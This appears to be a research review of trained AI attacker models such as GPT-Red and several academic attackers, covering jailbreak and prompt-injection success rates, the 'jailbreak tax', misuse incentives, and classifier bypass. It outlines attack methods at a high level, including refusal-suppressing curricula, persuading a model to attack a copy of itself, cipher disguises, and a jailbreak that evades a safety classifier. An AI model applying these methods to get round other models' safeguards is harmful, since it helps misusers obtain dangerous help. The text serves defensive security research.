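OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then ran GPT-Red against it in the competition scenarios. The average success rate was below 4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports about 3.8% and points out that many attacks would still get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be 62%. The real figure could be much lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

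This average can't be compared directly with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios rather than of attempts. It also doesn't show that GPT-Red is a weak attacker, because GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red hadn't trained against GPT-5.6. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on whole kinds of task, all of which it had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. Depending on the test, between 11% and just under 50% of the attacks worked. Higher rates are to be expected because the researchers had selected many of these attacks for their strength, but they show that 4% isn't a general limit on GPT-Red's success. By contrast, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6.

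All these comparisons concern prompt injection. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but less, and the researchers list them among the areas they want to cover better. The results may not carry over to jailbreaks. A program can often check whether an injection worked, while a jailbreak usually needs a judge whose errors the attacker could learn to exploit. Resisting an injection is also a different skill from refusing a harmful request. Almost all the targets were OpenAI models, so GPT-Red might do worse against models from other developers.

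OpenAI has also run a large automated search for universal jailbreaks. It reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the search used over 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years. The figure shows how much effort a developer will put into the search, but not whether a trained attacker finds more jailbreaks than a prompted one.

### Small attackers on new goals

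Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia trained a much smaller attacker, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. They trained it against one of three targets: a copy of itself, Google's Gemma 3 12B, or Mixtral 8x22B. The attack goals came from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for known weaknesses. They included software risks, such as writing malware, as well as the harmful content that most jailbreak tests cover.

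On the kinds of goal used in training, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B without training. On new kinds of goal, the best attacker succeeded 29% of the time and untrained Qwen3-8B 21%. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 38% on the new kinds of goal. All these rates are averages over two targets, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

The model that wasn't trained to attack was a fair baseline because it received the same detailed prompts, including a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise it. But it had normal safety training, so some of the improvement may come from greater willingness to attack. The 85% may also be somewhat inflated, because a language model judged those attacks using the same kind of marking scheme as in training, and the attacker could have learned to satisfy the scheme. For the new goals, garak's own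 programs measured success, and they were not used in training.

The fall from 85% to 29% is only partly a failure to transfer, because the judge also changed. On some of the new goals, neither attacker ever succeeded because the system that prepared the prompts had changed the goal too much. Still, the success rate on some others peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests the attacker was overfitting to its training goals. The untrained model's successful attacks were also slightly more varied than the trained model's.

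In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and the targets were Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The attacker tried to get detailed instructions for making dangerous substances, and a reply counted as a success only if it met every requirement of a strict marking scheme.

The method addresses sparse rewards by making the target easier to jailbreak at first. The attacker starts against a version of the target whose refusals the researchers have suppressed, then trains against versions that refuse more and more, ending with the original. One baseline trained the attacker directly against the original target. Another, called the propensity bound, rewards prompts according to replies from a more compliant version, adjusted for how likely the original is to give the same replies.

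For the first experiment, the researchers chose goals that an untrained attacker had never achieved in thousands of attempts, even with its refusals removed. They trained a separate attacker for each goal, in 12 combinations of goal and target. The gradual method had the highest average success rate in all 12, with rates from below 1% to 61% per attempt. Each baseline succeeded in only one combination.

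The high success rates against gpt-oss-120b are strong evidence that training can teach an attacker something new. The attacker had already stopped refusing before it was trained, so unwillingness doesn't explain its earlier failures, and the rates are for single attempts, so the later successes didn't come from trying more times. However, results varied a good deal between training runs, and some runs produced no successes against Gemma.

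The experiment also shows that a willing attacker still has to learn how to attack. With the propensity bound, attackers trained on a single goal often kept refusing the task. For one goal, the researchers removed these refusals before training, but only one of three attackers then succeeded.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained each attacker on eight goals together, then tested it on 39 others. The table gives the average success rate on the new goals with one attempt.

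| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Gradually harder targets | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The attackers did well on goals they had never practised, but all 47 goals were similar, so this is a narrower kind of transfer than Padmakumar and colleagues tested. The researchers also trained and tested each attacker on the same target, so the results don't show whether an attacker trained on Gemma would succeed against gpt-oss-120b or a closed model.

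Direct training did badly on Gemma but about as well as the gradual method on gpt-oss-120b, probably because the eight goals differed in difficulty and the attacker could learn from the easier ones first. Successful attackers from separate runs arrived at similar strategies, mostly giving the target an expert role or presenting the request as teaching.

The success rates are uncertain because they depend partly on the judge. When gpt-oss-120b was the target, it also judged its own replies, and other judges tended to score them lower. Pairs of judges agreed on 78% to 90% of replies. The two methods that modify the target need its weights, so only the developer could use them directly on a closed model.

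An earlier paper, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), reported even higher success. It trained "investigator" models to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. The investigator first learns to work backwards from a reply to a prompt that could have caused it. Reinforcement learning then improves its search, and repeated rounds encourage it to find kinds of prompts that it missed before. The investigators succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and elicited false statements 85% of the time. The results show that trained attackers can keep some variety. But AdvBench is an old and fairly easy test, and a score of 100% can't show how much better one attacker is than another.

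### What training does to the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues' curve predicts success from the difference between the two models' benchmark scores. Their attackers had no training in how to attack. One way to include such training is to add a term t to the equation:

logit(ASR) = kδ + b + t

The term t is the increase in the log odds of success due to training. It would be zero if training made no difference beyond general capability. Padmakumar and colleagues tested the same model before and after training, so their results give a rough estimate of t. The last column of the table uses the median slope of 1.73 to show the MMLU-Pro score that an untrained attacker starting at 60% would need for the same improvement.

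| Goals | Before training | After training | Odds of success multiplied by | Equivalent MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 34% | 85% | 11 | 86% |
| New | 21% | 29% | 1.6 | 66% |
| New, attacker trained against Qwen3-8B | 21% | 38% | 2.3 | 71% |

This comparison is only illustrative, because the slope comes from different goals and from 25 attempts instead of one. But it shows that the benefit of training depends heavily on what the attacker is asked to do. Training was equivalent to a very large rise in general capability on familiar goals, but to a rise of only 6 to 11 benchmark points on new ones.

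These results don't contradict the original finding that more capable models attack better when none of them has had special training. They shift the curve for trained attackers, but the size of the shift varies with the goals and the target, so researchers can't add a fixed amount to every prediction.

Benchmark scores are therefore a poor proxy for attacking ability when only some attackers have had special training. GPT-Red probably has about the same general knowledge as GPT-5.5, yet it is clearly the better attacker. The small attackers are weaker evidence against the curve than they seem, because size is only a rough guide to capability. The capability gap between Qwen3.5-9B and its targets may be smaller than their parameter counts suggest.

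General capability probably still matters after training. In a post on protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI says that its trained attackers improve as the models they start from get better at reasoning and planning. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its approach, though, and GPT-Red alone can't confirm it. To test it, researchers would have to give the same attack training to several models of different capability. If the curve of success rate against capability moved up but kept its slope, training would have helped all the models equally. A flatter curve would mean that training lets weaker models catch up.

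Training also affects how well the target resists attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the GPT-Red attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 is also more capable, but greater general capability alone is unlikely to have had so large an effect on one class of attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and attributes safety improvements to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among four flagship models tested in 2026. The testers found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated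 $14,000.

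## What an unaligned attacker adds for misusers and defenders

Training can make an attacker succeed far more often, but its success rate doesn't measure its usefulness, which is what it adds over the best alternative. A person who wants forbidden help could also search the web, ask a model that doesn't refuse, copy a jailbreak someone shared, or write one. A developer could pay human testers or wait for users to report problems.

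An attacker's success rate therefore doesn't measure how useful it is. An attacker that succeeds on 90% of requests adds almost nothing if a search engine would have answered them, as it did for half of the AdvBench requests that Mazeika and colleagues looked up. Even a 5% success rate could matter a great deal if nothing else provides the same help.

According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), Scale AI judges replies about computer attacks by what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target. A judge that counts both replies as successes doesn't record this difference.

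### Why attack another model at all?

A person with an unaligned attacker usually has a model that will answer harmful questions itself. That suggests an argument against expecting much misuse:

1. The person can ask the unaligned model directly.
2. Attacking another model is worth the trouble only if the target offers something more.
3. A target that offers more is usually a stronger model.
4. Attacks succeed less often against stronger targets.

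If all this is true, attackers are least likely to succeed against the targets most worth attacking. This conclusion is inferred from separate findings. Nobody has tested the argument as a whole, and each premise has exceptions.

There is fairly good evidence that people can get help with misuse simply by asking a model. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent six models 1,849 single-message prompts that people had written to get help with cyber misuse. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. One open model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or at most 18 replies each.

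The prompts used 20 tactics to get a model to cooperate, so plain requests alone might have got fewer answers. But an unlocked version of the open model would presumably have answered more. The figures also don't measure whether the open model's help was as good as a closed model's would have been.

Misusers can't always ask the attacker the harmful question directly. Kritz and colleagues turned closed models into attackers that might still refuse to answer it. They point out that someone who finds a target hard to jailbreak could persuade one model to attack, then use it for every later request, and so would have to do the difficult part only once.

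### What the target has to offer

A misuser who wants knowledge or skill will normally get more from a stronger target model, but may not need the extra strength. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that an open model from 2025 could do the same in most networks with the right tools built around it. This is an expert's opinion, not a test result, but if he's right, some attackers have little reason to jailbreak a leading model.

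Agents are different because they offer access as well as knowledge. An agent that reads a company's email is worth attacking even if it runs on a weak model. GPT-Red, for example, got the agent running the vending machine in OpenAI's office to cancel another customer's order. No chatbot could do that without access to the orders, however capable or willing it was, so a misuser couldn't get the same result by asking an unaligned model directly.

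Such targets are becoming more common. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says most AI applications were chatbots when the company opened its public testing platform in September 2024 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Companies now deploy agents that act for their users. The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, so jailbreak success rates are a poor guide to the danger.

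### Does a target's strength protect it?

The claim that more capable targets resist attacks better was already the least certain part of the argument, because those targets often also have better safety training. *GPT-Red* adds some support. OpenAI's researchers replayed attacks from the training run on GPT models that hadn't taken part in it, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later models. But the later models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so capability may not explain the difference.

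A trained attacker can succeed even when it is no more capable in general than its target. GPT-Red, for example, found working attacks against GPT-5.5, the model it was built from. But these were mostly prompt injections, and outsiders can't use GPT-Red.

Misusers can use some other training methods. *Red-TTT*, which has public code, keeps training the attacker while it works on each request, and needs only to send prompts to the target and read its replies. With 120 samples per request, its average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for repeated sampling from an unchanged attacker. A misuser with enough computing power could therefore do better than expected from the capability gap.

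Another way around the gap is to persuade a strong model to act as the attacker. Kritz and colleagues found that using a persuaded model against a fresh copy of itself, which makes the attacker as capable as the target, worked much better with newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, than with GPT-4o. The drawback for a misuser is that the attacker also runs on a company's servers, where the company can monitor it. An open model on the misuser's own computer leaves no record with a company.

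The argument is therefore most convincing when a person has a weaker open model and wants information from a well-defended chatbot. It is much less reassuring about agents or about attackers with special training.

### Are a jailbroken model's answers any good?

A stronger target offers a misuser more only if it still performs well after the jailbreak. This is hard to measure because few people can grade instructions for making a weapon, and researchers rarely have a version of the target without refusals to compare it with.

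In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers.

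The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only questions on which the jailbreak worked, so a refusal doesn't raise the tax. At one point the paper describes a successful jailbreak as one that produces the correct answer, which would leave no tax to measure. The formula makes sense only if any answer, right or wrong, counts as a success.

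The attacks that use a language model reduced accuracy the most. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about nine-tenths. The paper gives the largest loss as 92% in the abstract and 91% in the results. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, PAIR reduced accuracy by more than 80% and TAP by more than 40%. Both attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks tested reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

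Simply overriding the instruction to refuse didn't lower accuracy, so the safety training didn't cause the drop. PAIR may have done so badly because its attacker, the small model GPT-4o-mini, changed the questions as it disguised them. The researchers told the attackers in TAP and in one version of PAIR to alter only the context around a question, but an unusual context could also distract the target.

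These results show how a successful attack can leave a misuser worse off. Without refusals, Llama 3.1 70B got 93.9% of the GSM8K problems right, and the much smaller 8B model got 82.1%. After a 91% loss, the 70B model would get about 8% right. A person with an unaligned 8B model would do far better to ask it directly. In general, attacking a stronger model improves the answers only if

tax < 1 − (own model's accuracy / target's normal accuracy)

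For these two models, the tax has to be below about 13%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between a jailbreak's success rate and its tax, so a higher success rate doesn't mean better answers. They also found that the tax was about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the smaller models.

Anthropic researchers got a different result a year later. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of scientific questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) at its maximum reasoning setting.

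| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B), Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Jailbreaks | Eight, including PAIR and TAP | 28 templates, none needing a language model |
| Questions | Biology and maths | Science, mostly biology |
| Loss of accuracy | From almost none to about 91% | 33.1% on average for the weakest target, 7.7% for the strongest |
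| Did stronger targets lose less? | No | Yes |

Differences in the types of jailbreak probably explain much of the disagreement. In the newer test, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the question with a code or cipher, which stronger models are better at reading. In a sample of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy. A stronger model has no such advantage when the attacker has left out part of the question. The tests also used very different target models, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models.

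The 7.7% loss is close to a best case for the misuser, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and counted only the one that produced the most correct answers. Somebody who doesn't know the answers couldn't tell which one that was.

Even so, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning was more accurate than an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions. By the inequality above, an attack with a 7.7% tax is worthwhile for anyone whose own model is less than about 92% as accurate as the target. With a 33.1% tax, their model would have to be less than about 67% as accurate.

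Across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more, which could matter for attacks that build up over several turns.

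Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release. This is sensible, because some jailbreaks barely reduce capability. But the newer test includes no attacks written by a language model, so it can't show whether PAIR and TAP still greatly reduce capability. To find out, researchers could run both methods against current models, using a strong attacker model that doesn't refuse, and score the answers in the same way.

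### Evidence of criminal use

There is little public evidence of criminals using a language model to write jailbreaks. The studies of automated attackers describe experiments, and in a well-known real case, people appear to have written the jailbreaks themselves.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. Oathout and colleagues recount that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, a secondary source, the human operators told the model that it was doing authorised security testing and split the job into innocent-looking steps. On this account, people wrote the jailbreak themselves.

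The case supports the idea that a strong target can be worth jailbreaking. A group with a state's resources could have used an open model but chose a closed, better-defended one. The case doesn't show whether an automated attacker would have made the group more successful.

The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that criminals don't use such attackers, because companies often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the prompts they receive.

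### What defenders gain

A developer testing its own model wants to know whether an attack works and has no use for the harmful answer, so the argument against attacking stronger models doesn't apply. Even an attack that produces a useless answer can reveal a weakness worth fixing. An attacker's value to the developer depends on how many real, distinct weaknesses it finds that other testing would have missed, so fifty versions of the same trick may be little more useful than one.

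Developers also have advantages over outsiders. They can use their own helpful-only models as attackers, refine the attacks on the target model for as long as they like, and fix the weaknesses they find before anyone else has access to the target.

Human testers remain useful, but they are becoming harder to find. Fredrikson told Kahn that in Gray Swan's first competition, in 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models are now much harder to break, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Automated attackers can take over some of this work.

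Attacker models can also produce far more training data than people can. To test whether a better attacker makes better data, OpenAI trained models to resist direct prompt injections from three attackers. One was a fixed model with written instructions, another was a fixed model that could also practise on the target, and the third kept learning throughout. The targets trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. *GPT-Red* gives the result as a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to state, but the comparison is good evidence that a stronger attacker is more useful to a defender.

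The results for finished products are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection test as its best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, apart from one that the marking program had wrongly counted as a success. OpenAI changed more than the attack data between these models, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

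OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become more robust just by refusing legitimate requests. It reports that this wasn't the cause and that the model kept its normal abilities.

Developers can also use attackers to test the safeguards around a model. Many services run a classifier, a separate program that checks prompts and replies and blocks harmful ones. An attack may get past the model's refusals but not the classifier, or the reverse, and a developer needs to know which part failed. Gray Swan runs private tests for leading developers, using vetted people bound by confidentiality agreements. These testers sometimes attack models without their guardrails. Testing a model alone and then with its safeguards would show how much each layer contributes.

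### Why laboratory success may not carry over

Most success rates in the research literature come from attacks on a model alone. According to *GPT-Red*, its tests against the competition scenarios overstate what a real attacker could achieve because they left out OpenAI's other protections.

To see how much these protections could matter, suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of defeating the model's refusals. A classifier then lets through some share of the harmful replies, and the service may close the account after five attempts.

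| Protection | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 10% | 25 | 93% |
| Classifier that lets through 10% | 1% | 25 | 22% |
| Same classifier, account closed after five attempts | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| Classifier that lets through 92% | 9.2% | 25 | 91% |

Rate limits, like account bans, reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make in a given time. They most hinder attackers that rely on search. An attacker that learns from each failure also loses its later attempts, which are its best.

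The last row of the table is realistic. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts and three of the models it protects. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. But one, which an automated search had developed to evade classifiers, got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. With only 25 prompts, even a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as low as about 87%, but the classifier clearly offered little protection against this attack.

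Anthropic's own researchers ran that search, so the result doesn't show whether an outsider could have finished it before the company noticed and closed their account.

An attacker can also avoid some of these limits. For example, GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine, so most of its failures never reached the real one. A misuser could open several accounts, or use a jailbreak that somebody else has already perfected. A high success rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't predict the rate against a protected service, but the service's owner can't ignore it, because it shows how much depends on the other safeguards.

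### The decision to withhold attackers

OpenAI has kept GPT-Red for internal use. It says it wants to keep the malicious abilities it trained into the model away from people who would misuse them, while its products still benefit from the training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes that the company calls the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it, though OpenAI's announcement is more restrained.

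Kritz and colleagues published their method but withheld the prompts that get a model to carry out attacks. In the Scale AI ethics statement, they defend disclosure on the grounds that the techniques are simple, resemble published ones, and would be within reach of any determined team. They also give this ease as their reason for keeping the prompts private. These positions are compatible if the method teaches other researchers something while the prompts would mainly save a misuser time.

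Withholding attack prompts and models prevents other researchers from checking results that depend on them, and smaller developers from testing their products with the best attackers. GPT-Red mostly benefits OpenAI's own models. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models, so that they can measure the jailbreak tax on tasks that are actually harmful.

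Cyber defenders make a similar complaint about ordinary models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them face high refusal rates. Willison argues that the Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

Developers can limit access to vetted users instead of releasing a model fully or keeping it secret. In August 2026, OpenAI offered approved defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it followed with a specialised model, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, trained to stay within limits set by a security researcher. A developer could share an attacker model in the same way, running it on its own servers and recording how it is used. It could instead share the attacks after fixing the weaknesses they exploit.

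The case for withholding GPT-Red is stronger than the case for withholding the prompts from Kritz and colleagues. GPT-Red is most effective at taking control of agents, where misusers have the most to gain and can't get the same result by asking an open model. Nobody could recall its weights after a release, and defenders at other companies would need time to train against it. The prompts date from early 2025 and worked on models that developers have since replaced. If they no longer work on current models, publishing them would give misusers little and would let other researchers check the original results.
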